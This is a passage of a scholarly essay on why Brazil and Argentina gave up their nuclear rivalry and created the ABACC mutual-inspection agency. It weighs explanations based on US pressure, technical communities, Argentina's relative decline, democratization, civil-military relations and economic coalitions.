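# Why Brazil and Argentina gave up their nuclear rivalry: the competing scholarly explanations

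## The two nuclear programmes and the agreements that ended the rivalry

Brazil and Argentina, the two largest countries in South America, competed from the 1950s on to lead the continent in nuclear technology. By the mid-1980s both had plants, finished or half-built, that could in time have made material for a bomb, and both kept some of them closed to international inspectors. In 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives of every kind and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which experts from each country inspect the other's facilities. No other pair of countries has such an agency. Scholars have attributed the outcome to the return of democracy, the opening of the two economies, trust and a shared identity, ties between nuclear experts, Argentina's decline relative to Brazil, and pressure from the United States. They start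 from the same events and disagree mostly about which ones matter.

Argentina and Brazil were rivals long before they had nuclear programmes. Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, traces the rivalry to the Spanish and Portuguese empires and to a war in the 1820s that ended with the creation of Uruguay as a buffer between the two countries. They have not fought since. Carasales was an Argentine ambassador and drew on talks with colleagues who had negotiated the agreements, so he gives an insider's view. By his account, the nuclear race had less to do with national security than with keeping up with a competitor. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear work, each country claimed the board seat reserved for the most advanced nuclear state in the region. The agency could not decide between them, and they ended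 up taking turns.

### What each country built

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A country that wants nuclear power can enrich the uranium, raising that share to a few per cent, or use natural uranium in a reactor that slows neutrons with heavy water. Either choice can also lead to a weapon. The same enrichment machines can raise the share to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer, and uranium reactors make plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel.

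Argentina chose natural uranium for its nuclear power stations, so they did not depend on a foreign supplier of enriched fuel who might one day stop deliveries. The first station, Atucha I, came from West Germany and the second, Embalse, from Canada. International inspectors had access to both, but not to the gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, where Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) worked in secret on enriching uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers. The government announced the plant only in November 1983. It looked suspicious from outside because a country whose power stations burn natural uranium has little obvious need to enrich it, though Argentina also built research reactors for export, which need enriched fuel. The CNEA was also working on reprocessing at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

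Brazil bought its first power reactor, which runs on enriched uranium, from the American firm Westinghouse. Officers and scientists complained that Argentina was gaining more independence for its money. In 1975 the military government of President Ernesto Geisel responded by signing an agreement with West Germany for eight large reactors by 1990, at a cost of about $10 billion, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Geisel told his National Security Council that the government did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should leave the option open.

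The German deal was a poor way to keep that option. A 1976 agreement gave IAEA inspectors full access to every facility of the joint programme, according to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), an archival history of ABACC's origins. The deal offered an experimental enrichment method, the "jet nozzle", which never became competitive. Only one of the eight reactors has ever produced power, and *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) listed one more at the same site as still under construction.

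The armed forces concluded that even a successful German programme would not make Brazil independent. From the end of the 1970s each service pursued its own project outside international inspection. The civilian National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) coordinated these projects, which became known as the parallel programme. The Air Force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. The Army planned a graphite reactor fuelled with natural uranium, which is well suited to making plutonium. The Navy built centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes, and justified them as a source of fuel for a future nuclear submarine. Only the Navy got far, with an enrichment plant at the Aramar centre in Iperó, about 100 kilometres from São Paulo.

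### Inspections, treaties and "peaceful" explosions

None of this secret work was illegal, because the safeguards that Brazil and Argentina had accepted did not cover it. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material has not gone into explosives. A plant's operator declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to verify this. Safeguards may cover a single plant, often because the foreign supplier insists on it, or all of a country's nuclear material, in which case they are called "full-scope". Brazil and Argentina accepted safeguards on what foreigners had helped them build but refused full-scope safeguards, so they were free to run home-grown plants without inspection.

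Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, would have ended that freedom. The NPT allows five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while every other member must renounce them and accept full-scope safeguards. According to Carasales, both governments objected that the treaty made nuclear weapons legitimate for a few states and subjected everyone else to controls that those few had designed but did not have to bear. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, described the two countries' stance as a "nuclear theology".

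The complaint about the treaty was accurate, but it was also a convenient reason not to join. A government with a bomb project to hide and a government that simply resented unequal treatment would both have stayed out, so the refusal to join is weak evidence of what either country intended.

Argentina signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967 and makes Latin America a zone free of nuclear weapons, but did not ratify it. Brazil ratified the treaty but declined to waive a clause that postponed its entry into force until every state in the region had joined and several other conditions had been met, so the treaty did not bind Brazil either. Both countries objected to the treaty's inspection procedures, which they thought threatened commercial secrets, and both read it as permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, which are blasts for civil purposes such as digging a canal.

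A nuclear device that can excavate a harbour can also destroy a city, and India had tested one in 1974 and called it peaceful. As long as Brazil and Argentina reserved the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, their promises to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes did not rule out building a device indistinguishable from a bomb.

Strategists would expect two countries in this position to fall into a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten the other into matching them, even if neither wants a war. An enrichment plant is an almost ideal trigger because the neighbour cannot tell from outside whether the product is meant for submarines or warheads, and may decide that waiting to find out is too dangerous. But a security dilemma requires fear, and rivals who care only about prestige can end up acquiring much the same equipment as rivals who are afraid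 of each other. Telling the two apart requires looking at how each government behaved when it learned of the other's secrets.

### The sequence of events

- **19 October 1979:** Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle a dispute over dams on the Paraná River.
- **17 May 1980:** Presidents Jorge Videla of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil, both generals, sign a nuclear cooperation accord in Buenos Aires.
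- **10 December 1983:** Raúl Alfonsín takes office and ends military rule in Argentina.
- **15 March 1985:** José Sarney takes office and ends military rule in Brazil.
- **30 November 1985:** Alfonsín and Sarney issue a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu (the Iguaçu declaration).
- **July 1987:** Sarney visits the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.
- **8 April 1988:** Alfonsín joins Sarney to inaugurate the Aramar centre at Iperó.
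- **28 November 1990:** Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil agree at Foz do Iguaçu to a common accounting system and mutual inspections.
- **18 July 1991:** The two countries sign the Guadalajara agreement, which renounces all nuclear explosives and creates ABACC.
- **13 December 1991:** Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA sign a four-party agreement on full-scope safeguards.
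- **10 February 1995:** Argentina joins the NPT.
- **18 September 1998:** Brazil joins the NPT.

Sources differ on when Argentina joined the NPT. Argentina's ambassador to the United Nations reported that his government had deposited its accession in Washington on 10 February 1995 and in London a week later (Cardenas, 1995, *Letter dated 23 February 1995 from the Permanent Representative of Argentina*). Accounts that give 1994 probably use the date of the Argentine Congress's vote, 23 December 1994 (United Nations, 1995, *Note verbale dated 24 January 1995 from the Permanent Mission of Argentina*).

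The agreements of the 1980s required little of either country. In the Iguaçu declaration, one of the texts in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Argentina and Brazil* (1988), the presidents restated their commitment to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and set up a joint working group under the two foreign ministries. Later declarations added visits and exchanges of information. Carasales stresses that until 1989 the words "inspection", "control" and "safeguarding" appeared in none of the documents the two countries signed. This is slightly too strong, because a protocol of December 1986 provides for joint work on safeguards techniques. But those techniques were for meeting obligations to the IAEA, and the protocol gave neither country a right to check on the other.

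The change came in November 1990, when Menem and Collor signed the *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, whose English text Burns (1990) sent to American nuclear regulators within a week. The two presidents approved a single accounting system for all nuclear activities in both countries. The first steps, due within 45 days, were to exchange lists of every nuclear facility, declare opening inventories of material, and carry out the first inspections of each other's central records. They also agreed to negotiate joint safeguards with the IAEA and to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force, which they did in 1994 after securing amendments that left special inspections to the IAEA.

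At Guadalajara the following July, the two governments gave up peaceful nuclear explosions because, they said, "at present no technical distinction can be made" between a peaceful device and a military one. By the end of 1991 they had therefore agreed to nearly all the NPT's requirements while still refusing to join it. Joining the treaty in 1995 and 1998 ended a diplomatic quarrel, but they had already decided to accept inspection in 1990 and 1991.

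### How ABACC works

Each country reports its nuclear material and every change in the stock to ABACC, using the common accounting system, and ABACC sends inspectors to check the reports. According to NTI, an American group that tracks weapons of mass destruction, the inspectors audit the books, count items, measure material, take samples, and check cameras and seals. The inspectors, around a hundred people, normally work in the two national nuclear establishments, which lend them to ABACC for each mission. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, but while on a mission they answer only to ABACC's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro. A commission of four, two from each country, oversees the secretariat. The negotiators first planned a simpler system in which CNEN would inspect Argentina and CNEA would inspect Brazil. According to *"A verification cotton" between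 crystals*, they dropped the idea because any discrepancy would have set one government directly against the other, whereas an independent body could absorb the shock, like the cotton wool of the article's title. The IAEA works alongside ABACC and draws its own conclusions. Dunlap reports that ABACC carried out 114 inspections across 77 sites in 2020.

### Whether there was a bomb programme to give up

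The evidence does not show that Argentina was on its way to the bomb, though writers on the case often call it "rollback", which suggests that both countries were and then turned back. Carasales states flatly that neither country ever started a weapons programme. An Argentine diplomat might be expected to write that, but less interested parties have reached similar conclusions. Doyle's *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* summarises a 1998 workshop organised by a defence contractor and the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory. It records little evidence that either government ever decided to build a weapon, and none that Argentina worked on turning nuclear material into one.

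Brazil's aims are harder to judge. The same workshop summary records that some in the Brazilian military wanted a nuclear explosive and saw the secret programme as the way to get it. A document of November 1984, signed by General Danilo Venturini as secretary of the National Security Council, listed the production of nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes among the parallel programme's objectives. Venturini later said he had meant engineering work, such as opening a channel. A congressional inquiry in 1990 reported that an Air Force institute had drawn up designs for two atomic devices. However, Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that the advocates of a weapon never dominated the armed forces and that the Navy, which won the struggle for money and authority, argued against building one.

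These findings are compatible. Some officers wanted a bomb, or at least the means to make one, and the service with the working technology did not. Nobody has produced evidence that a Brazilian president decided to build a weapon. Venturini's document comes closest. It uses the word "peaceful", but that does not rule out a weapon, because the device would have been the same either way.

A joint Brazilian and British project has gone further and questioned whether the rivalry was ever nuclear. In March 2012 it held a critical oral history, a group interview in which former officials answer questions with declassified documents in front of them. Drawing on this and other evidence, the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes the case as a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of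 Nuclear Cooperation*, which introduces the published oral history, credits the two governments with "averting a competitive spiral". Both descriptions can be true only if the spiral had not yet begun.

The word "rollback" is still usable if it means only that both countries gave up nuclear explosives and the right to run uninspected plants. Both demonstrably did so, whatever their generals had intended.

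### Two tests for an explanation

A good explanation should fit the timing of each step. The two military governments signed the first nuclear accord in 1980, their civilian successors opened their enrichment plants to each other in 1987 and 1988, and new presidents in both countries accepted inspections in 1990 and 1991. A cause that arose after one of these steps cannot explain it, and a cause that had been present for years can explain the timing only in combination with something that changed then.

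An explanation should also fit both countries, and the differences between them help test it. Unlike Brazil, Argentina lost a war with Britain in 1982. Brazil's armed forces kept some control over nuclear policy after Argentina's had lost it, and Brazil joined the NPT three and a half years later than Argentina. Because an agreement needs both governments to sign, a cause that affected only one of them may still be part of the explanation, provided separate evidence shows that the other was already willing to sign.

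## The 1979–80 accords between military governments: US pressure, technical ties and Argentina's decline

In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were divided most sharply over the Paraná River, which flows south from Brazil, forms part of the border with Paraguay and runs on into Argentina. In 1966 Brazil and Paraguay agreed to explore a large hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, a few kilometres above the Argentine border. Argentina wanted to build another with Paraguay at Corpus, downstream. The plans conflicted because Brazil would control how much water flowed from Itaipu to Corpus, while a high dam at Corpus would raise the river below Itaipu and reduce the drop in water level that powered its turbines. Brazil went ahead with Itaipu anyway, and the two countries' delegates clashed over it regularly at the United Nations.

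Generals Alejandro Lanusse of Argentina and Emílio Médici of Brazil declared their countries' friendship at a summit in March 1972 but reached no agreement on the dams. Serious talks began only after the Argentine coup of March 1976. Videla, the new president, wanted better relations with Brazil and sent Oscar Camilión, a former deputy foreign minister, as ambassador. The foreign ministers of Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay met five times in 1977 and 1978. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat, later recalled that the essential terms were ready before President Geisel of Brazil left office in March 1979. Geisel's successor, Figueiredo, had lived in Argentina as a child while his family was in exile, and he wanted to settle the dispute.

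According to the Wilson Center's oral history, Argentina accepted Brazil's plans for Itaipu in the October 1979 settlement, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty on the river's use. The treaty fixed water levels that left room for both dams. Seven months later, Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president in more than four decades to visit Argentina, a visit that produced the nuclear accord. The accord listed eight areas of cooperation, including exchanges of experts and joint research. Officials also had some trade in mind, with Brazil's heavy-equipment factory making parts for Argentina's next power reactor, Atucha II, and Argentina supplying uranium concentrate and metal tubes for reactor fuel. The accord did not renounce nuclear explosions or provide for inspections.

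The documents gathered for the oral history include four earlier attempts to draft a nuclear agreement between 1967 and 1979, three Brazilian and one Argentine. An explanation of the 1980 accord therefore has to show why this attempt worked when the others had not.

### American pressure and the "shield"

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had designed and the United States had supplied with heavy water. Exporting governments concluded that civil nuclear trade could help a country build a bomb. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, brought the main exporters together in secret, and the resulting Nuclear Suppliers Group began to restrict what its members sold. The United States also withdrew its guarantee of fuel for Brazil's first power reactor.

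Jimmy Carter attacked Brazil's nuclear agreement with West Germany during his 1976 presidential campaign and kept up the pressure in office. West Germany did not cancel the deal, but Spektor writes that Carter persuaded it in 1977 to hold back enrichment and reprocessing technology. Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in such technology without full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 then made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. The United States also put direct pressure on Argentina. It refused to sell Argentina low-enriched uranium for a research reactor that Argentina was exporting to Peru, and opposed Argentina's plan to buy a third power reactor and a heavy-water plant without accepting full-scope safeguards.

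Brazil and Argentina, as Castro Neves put it, "were sitting side by side on the defendants' bench". Spektor explains how American pressure led them to cooperate in resisting American demands. Neither could stop the exporters from tightening their rules, and both thought that joining the NPT was too much to concede in return for renewed supplies. If they worked together, their diplomats could take common positions at the IAEA and elsewhere, and their nuclear industries could depend a little less on outsiders. An open partnership would also make it harder for foreigners to claim that South America was on the edge of an arms race. Spektor calls this cooperation a "shield" against the non-proliferation rules.

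The text of the accord supports this reading. It contains no promise about explosives and no form of inspection. If the two governments had been giving in to Washington, it would probably have included at least one of these.

Etel Solingen, a political scientist who traces nuclear policy to the economic interests of governing coalitions, argues that American pressure was roughly constant and so cannot explain when the two countries changed course. This is only partly right for the 1980 accord, because the pressure rose steeply between 1974 and 1978. Zaccato finds in *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* that the two countries drew closer when Washington was toughest on them.

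US pressure gave both governments a reason to cooperate, but it does not explain why they signed in 1980 and not in 1977. Argentina proposed a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1976, while the pressure was still building. Brazilian officials, who were still counting on West Germany, were not interested. In a joint communiqué of January 1977, the two governments spoke well of nuclear cooperation, but they signed no agreement for three years. In that time the German programme slowed down, leaving Brazil with idle technicians and lower expectations, and the dam dispute ended.

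American pressure encouraged the two countries to cooperate, but it also encouraged them to build the uninspected plants that made their cooperation look suspicious from abroad. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's CNEA, said at the oral history that the decision to develop gaseous diffusion "was a consequence of Carter's policy". In June 1978, three months after Carter signed the Non-Proliferation Act, CNEA's leaders proposed the project that became Pilcaniyeu. Brazil's armed forces won approval for the parallel programme the following year.

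### Findley's plan and the later embargoes

One US congressman did propose something close to what the two countries eventually accepted. Paul Findley, an Illinois Republican, visited Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977 to argue for mutual inspections. *Letter from US Congressman Paul Findley to Brazilian Vice-President Adalberto Pereira* (Findley, 1977) suggested that both countries renounce any intention of building a nuclear device and let each other inspect their nuclear facilities. They would not have to join the NPT.

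The idea won little support. The vice-president's report, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, treats it as Findley's personal proposal, and Brazilian officials dismissed it for that reason. The Carter administration was sceptical too. But Argentina's foreign ministry liked the plan, according to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, partly because it might reassure Canada, an important supplier that had tightened its rules after the Indian test.

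American officials later changed their position. According to the Wilson Center, they had seen that hard bargaining was not working, and the CIA was reporting that neither country had a weapons programme. Under President Reagan, shortly before Secretary of State George Shultz travelled to Brazil, the State Department told the Argentine embassy that it would welcome either mutual inspections or a joint renunciation of nuclear devices. The Wilson Center Digital Archive notes that Findley had proposed both. The United States also helped pay for joint training of Argentine and Brazilian experts in accounting for nuclear material.

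Patti and Mallea (2018), in *American seeds of ABACC*, conclude that Findley's proposals contained the core ideas behind ABACC. The resemblance is real, but Werner Ungerer, a West German ambassador, had already suggested a similar body in 1974. His regional inspection agency, SUDATOM, would have been modelled on Europe's Euratom, with Brazil and Argentina as its first members. That proposal did not persuade Brazil either. The best evidence for Findley's influence is that Argentine officials went on proposing mutual inspections to Brazil for years. There is no comparable evidence that he changed the mind of any Brazilian official.

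Pressure on Brazil increased again in the late 1980s, this time over rockets. Brazil was developing a satellite launcher, which uses technology similar to a ballistic missile's, and there were reports that Brazilian engineers were helping Iraq extend the range of its Scud missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting countries formed in 1987, cut Brazil off from foreign technology. By 1992 the US Department of Commerce had put the launcher and two of Brazil's Sonda rockets on a list of projects of concern.

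The embargo's timing counts against Solingen's claim that pressure was constant. The embargo could also explain why Brazil accepted inspections in 1990, but its effect on nuclear policy is a guess until better archival evidence is found. Spektor, who used the newly opened archives, reports the embargo but cites no document connecting it to Brazil's nuclear decisions. He adds that Argentina, which had its own missile programme, joined Brazil first to resist the missile rules and then to negotiate its way into them. Here again, cooperation looks like a shield against outside pressure.

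### What the engineers did

While the diplomats argued about water, nuclear specialists from the two countries got on well. They had trained together in Europe and the United States and met at international conferences. Isabella Alcañiz and Sara Kutchesfahani, the scholars most associated with this explanation, argue that these specialists formed a technical community that shared ideas about nuclear policy and carried them to their governments.

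The earliest good evidence comes from Atucha I. Its director, Jorge Cosentino, received a Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, in 1973. In June 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, he received a delegation from Brazil's War College, accompanied by Castro Neves. Cosentino told the delegation that Brazilian technicians could come and learn whatever they wanted. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* reports, from the Brazilian files, that he gave two reasons. The two countries had chosen different reactor fuels, so each could learn from the other, and cooperation would answer "malicious" claims that either country was seeking a bomb.

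Cosentino's second reason is essentially Spektor's shield argument, but Cosentino, an engineer, gave it almost six years before the accord and more than two years before Carter's election. The idea also reached Geisel, in a memorandum from Brazil's foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, that set out the advantages of cooperation. Geisel wrote on it that nuclear cooperation would be possible only after the two countries had resolved their "pending issues", Itaipu among them.

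That note is one of the most useful documents in this history. It shows that the president had the experts' argument in front of him and did not reject it, but put it off until the question of the dams was settled, which is what happened. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap 2017) dates a serious and continuous effort at nuclear cooperation to nearly a decade before either country returned to electoral democracy, and places it in "diplomatic and high political circles". The people who mattered were often officials who could reach a minister, rather than scientists acting on their own.

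Once the dam dispute was over, specialists helped shape an agreement that politicians had already decided to make. Carlos Castro Madero, the head of CNEA, knew his counterpart at Brazil's CNEN, Hervásio de Carvalho, from the IAEA's board, and Ornstein thought their friendship had helped the 1980 agreements along. In February 1980 Castro Madero brought a list of possible joint projects to Brazil. The head of Brazil's state nuclear company complained that the list was a jumble and picked out five projects he thought worth studying.

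Much the same thing happened ten years later. In the short essay *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, Luers credits the experts with a "founding influence" on ABACC. Safeguards specialists did draft the common accounting system over about a year, and it helped that many had met on training courses. But Marco Marzo, one of the Brazilians involved and later ABACC's secretary, recalled that Menem and Collor surprised the specialists by announcing a separate organisation to run the system.

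The technical community probably helped the two governments write the accords faster and made them work better. But it is hard to argue that it caused them, because the same people had been making the same case since 1974 without result until the politics changed in 1979.

### A weaker Argentina

A third explanation starts from the balance of power. Resende-Santos (2002), in *The Origins of Security Cooperation in the Southern Cone*, attributes the accords to strategic and military-organizational causes that pushed the two countries towards a settlement "independently but simultaneously". The strategic causes were Argentina's decline relative to Brazil and its dangerous quarrel with Chile. The military-organizational causes lay in what the generals wanted for their own institution. In Brazil, Geisel and Figueiredo were trying to weaken the army's hardliners and prepare a controlled return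 to civilian rule. Spektor notes that, on this view, friendship with Argentina let Figueiredo signal to his fellow officers that the transition would go ahead.

This account explains both signatures without assuming that both countries signed for the same reason. Its weak point is the word "simultaneously". If the causes were independent, the two countries became ready to settle at the same time by chance. That is possible, but Carter was pressuring both of them in those years, and a shared cause makes the timing less surprising.

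Schenoni (2018), in *The Argentina-Brazil Regional Power Transition*, offers a more formal theory. He begins with a contradiction. Some theorists of international relations expect peace when two rivals are equally strong, and others when one is clearly stronger. Both groups expect trouble when one rival overtakes the other, and Brazil overtook Argentina without a war. Schenoni's answer is that these theories leave out domestic coalitions, the groups that gain from a particular foreign policy. In this case the groups that gained from rivalry were protected industrialists, state planners and the military. If such a coalition is influential in both countries, Schenoni calls them similar. Combining similarity with the size of the power gap gives four situations:

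| | Competitive coalitions in both countries | Competitive coalition in only one |
|---|---|---|
| **Small power gap** | Peace, because war would cost both sides too much | Peace, because one side has stopped competing |
| **Large power gap** | High risk of war | Peace, because the weaker side accepts the other's lead |

Schenoni argues that when one of two equal rivals pulls ahead, they move towards war unless the declining country first breaks up the domestic coalition that supports the rivalry. If it does, the gap can widen safely. Governments do not normally attack their own supporters, so Schenoni adds that they do so only if something outside the rivalry makes war less attractive or reform easier.

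He then applies this to Argentina. In 1951 its economy was about the same size as Brazil's, but by the 1980s Brazil had about three times Argentina's material capabilities, measured by an index of population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, energy use, and iron and steel production. The outside shocks came in 1977. In February Carter announced a large cut in aid to Argentina because of its human rights abuses. In May an arbitration went against Argentina in its dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of the continent. By the end of 1978 Argentina and Chile were close to war, and it would have been reckless for Argentina to enter a conflict with Brazil as well.

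In June 1977 Videla's economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, freed interest and exchange rates and ended almost all subsidised credit. This hurt industrialists and the officials who had planned industrial growth. Landowners and financiers, who stood to gain from larger markets and peaceful borders, became more influential. General Juan Guglialmelli, a nationalist on the losing side, warned that the dam treaty and the economic policy together would make Argentina Brazil's "minor partner", but by October 1979 Videla was strong enough to ignore him.

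Schenoni also tests the rival explanations by asking whether each supposed cause was present and whether it appeared just before the agreements. Trade fails because it was at a historic low of $760 million in 1976. It had more than doubled by 1980, but probably as a result of the rapprochement. International institutions also fail, since the two countries shared almost none that could have helped.

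Schenoni's own explanation requires the attack on the old coalition to come before important negotiations, but he dates Camilión's intensive talks with Brazil to May 1977, a month before the key reform. He treats the closeness of the two dates as support. A fairer reading is that Videla had already decided to talk to Brazil, and the reforms later made the terms easier to accept. Videla's government had used free-market language since 1976, which supports the theory slightly, though using such language is not the same as breaking a coalition.

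The theory also fits the dams better than the nuclear accord. The groups that Schenoni describes as losing power included state planners who wanted home-grown technology. CNEA was full of such people, but it did not lose power under Videla, and it began its secret enrichment project in 1978, a year after the financial reform. Argentina was not the weaker party in nuclear technology either. It had been running a nuclear power station since 1974, and Brazilian officials thought Brazil had to catch up. Argentina's overall decline gave it a good reason to stop fighting over Itaipu, which removed the obstacle that Geisel had named. But the decline does not explain why the two countries then chose to cooperate on nuclear technology. The shield explains that choice better.

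Finally, Schenoni's argument is almost entirely about Argentina, so Brazil's decision to settle needs a separate explanation. A rising power might have preferred to wait for still better terms, but the Wilson Center's historians point out that Brazil did not see itself as one. Its generals faced inflation, a growing foreign debt and a public that wanted them gone, which gave them their own reasons to settle.

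### Cooperation before democracy

Both leaders who made the accords were unelected generals, so democracy cannot have started the cooperation. Few historians of the case would now dispute this. *An international history of the Brazilian-Argentine rapprochement* (2014) traces the first efforts to the 1960s, and Resende-Santos, quoted by Schenoni, writes that the agreements of the mid-1980s "did not begin cooperation de novo". Argentina had an elected government from May 1973 until the coup of March 1976, and those were some of the worst years of the dam dispute. Military rule does not explain the cooperation either, since two generals had met in 1972 without settling anything.

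The accords between the military governments disprove only the claim that democracy came first. The 1980 accord was an agreement to trade and consult, and both governments went on building secret enrichment plants. The two countries agreed to let each other's inspectors in only ten years later, after two changes of government in each.

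## The acceptance of inspections in 1990–91: democracy or economic liberalization

Civilians governed both Argentina and Brazil from March 1985, but the two countries did not agree to inspect each other's nuclear plants until November 1990. If civilian rule led to the inspections, it took more than five years to do so.

Argentina caused little of the delay. In March 1985 Alfonsín raised the idea of mutual inspections with representatives of Tancredo Neves, whom Brazil's Congress had chosen as the next president. Neves died soon afterwards, and his vice-president, Sarney, governed instead. In May Alfonsín's foreign minister, Dante Caputo, sent Brazil a proposal for "a system of bilateral control" of nuclear activities. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, the system would have been independent of the IAEA but credible to it, and neither country would have had to join the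 NPT. The Brazilian ambassador Rubens Barbosa noted that it would also make the uninspected part of Argentina's programme look more legitimate. In 1986 Argentina proposed a larger body, open to other Latin American countries, and revived the name SUDATOM for it. One aim was to prepare both countries to withdraw their reservations to the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

Sarney did not accept these offers. The Iguaçu declaration of November 1985 created a working group instead, and he left formal inspections to his successor because the armed forces limited what he could do.

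Around 1990, Brazil began to accept inspections, and Argentina, which had already offered bilateral ones, also agreed to full-scope IAEA safeguards. Brazil's change was the bigger one, and an explanation that works only for Argentina does not account for it.

### Democracy as a source of trust

Democratic peace theory starts from the finding that liberal democracies hardly ever go to war with each other. Solingen (1994) noted in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that nobody had systematically extended the theory to nuclear weapons, so she built the argument herself before criticising it. In her version, elected leaders answer to voters, parliaments and a free press, so foreigners can see what a government is doing and how much support it has. A stable democracy's treaties also bind its next government. Two democracies should therefore worry less about being cheated and find it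 easier to give up nuclear options together. If either country is a dictatorship, both have more reason to keep those options open.

Solingen finds the democratic explanation reasonable but poorly supported. She writes that scholars usually assume dictatorships make less reliable partners but seldom test that assumption. Most of the evidence for a democratic peace comes from rich, stable democracies, and neither Argentina nor Brazil was one in 1985. Nuclear history does not fit the explanation well either. Elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on disarmament, while a very mixed group of Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco and two generals signed the 1980 accord.

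These cases show that democracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear cooperation in general. It may still have been necessary for Brazil and Argentina to accept mutual inspections, which required much more trust than the 1980 accord.

A more direct problem is that civilian rule did not make Brazil transparent. Solingen points out that parts of the military continued the parallel programme even after the drafters of the 1988 constitution tried to put all nuclear work under democratic control. Spektor notes that news of a test site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, got out in 1986, but the government denied it until 1990. A neighbour could learn from such leaks that there was something to worry about, but had no way to check.

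Defenders of the democratic explanation can reasonably reply that Brazil accepted inspections soon after its transition to democracy ended in 1990. Brazilian voters had not elected Sarney. Collor, who took office in March 1990, was the first president they had chosen directly since the military took power in 1964, and he agreed to inspections eight months later. But Collor also brought a free-market programme and was ready to confront the armed forces, so the timing cannot show whether his election, his economic programme or his stance toward the military mattered. Nor does democracy explain Argentina's interest in inspections, which its diplomats had favoured under military rule.

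### Civilians against their own armed forces

The political scientist Arturo Sotomayor Velázquez bases his explanation on the weakness of the new democracies. In *Civil-Military Affairs and Security Institutions in the Southern Cone* (2004), he argues that civilian leaders built joint institutions mainly to gain control over their own armed forces, which they deeply distrusted.

He names three mechanisms. The first is "omnibalancing", in which a government that fears its own military officers makes friends with a foreign rival, leaving the officers without an enemy to justify their budgets and their place in politics. The second, "policy handling", means moving decisions to people the president controls. Once nuclear policy became a matter for international negotiation, diplomats could run it. The third, "managing uncertainty", draws on the idea that leaders who may soon lose power try to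 make their policies hard to undo, which a treaty does better than a presidential order.

*Nuclear Logics in Latin America* (Sotomayor Velázquez, 2010), a draft conference paper, describes the threats to both presidents. Menem faced attempted coups, and Collor inherited officers who had prepared to test a nuclear device in a shaft about 1,000 feet deep at Cachimbo.

In September 1990 Collor flew to Cachimbo and, in front of the press, threw a shovelful of lime into the shaft to mark its closing. José Goldemberg, the physicist who served as his science minister, later said that some of the groups involved had been "out of control". He said they had talked of exploding a device just before General Figueiredo left office in 1985, hoping that national pride would restore public support for the military. If Goldemberg was right, the explosion was meant for a Brazilian audience, as one would expect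 from Sotomayor Velázquez's argument. But Goldemberg belonged to the government that took credit for stopping the project.

Distrust of the officers cannot explain the timing alone, because Alfonsín and Sarney had the same motive. Alfonsín acted on it, or at least tried to. Sarney, with the parallel programme still running, arguably needed outside help against his officers more than Collor did, but he was too weak to seek it. Spektor calls Menem and Collor both "willing and able" to limit the military's role in nuclear decisions, and in Brazil being able mattered more. Collor had won a national election, and Solingen puts his approval rating at close to 90 per cent in early 1990. Distrust of the officers explains what a Brazilian president could gain from inspections, and Collor's political strength helps explain why Brazil accepted them in 1990 and not in 1985.

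Collor also closed the shaft two months before he and Menem agreed to inspections, so he did not need a nuclear treaty to overrule the officers who had dug it. A treaty was useful mainly for guarding against what might happen after he left office, which he did in 1992.

### Solingen's two coalitions

Solingen attributes the acceptance of inspections to economic policy. In her theory, a government's nuclear policy depends on who keeps it in power and how those supporters earn their living.

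A liberalizing coalition rests on people who gain from open markets. They include investors who can easily move their money abroad, exporters, banks and industrial groups large enough to survive without protection, and the skilled workers these firms employ. The coalition usually also includes central banks and other monetary agencies, along with many managers, scientists and other professionals. Solingen prefers "liberalizing" to "liberal" because such governments, which need not be democratic, open the economy selectively and gradually, often with the state in charge.

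An inward-looking coalition draws on those who would lose from economic liberalization: firms that compete with imports, small businesses, unskilled workers, state employees, and politicians who depend on state companies for jobs to hand out. Armed forces that import their weapons may also join, since economic reform often cuts their budgets. In the Middle East and South Asia, such coalitions often attract radical religious movements.

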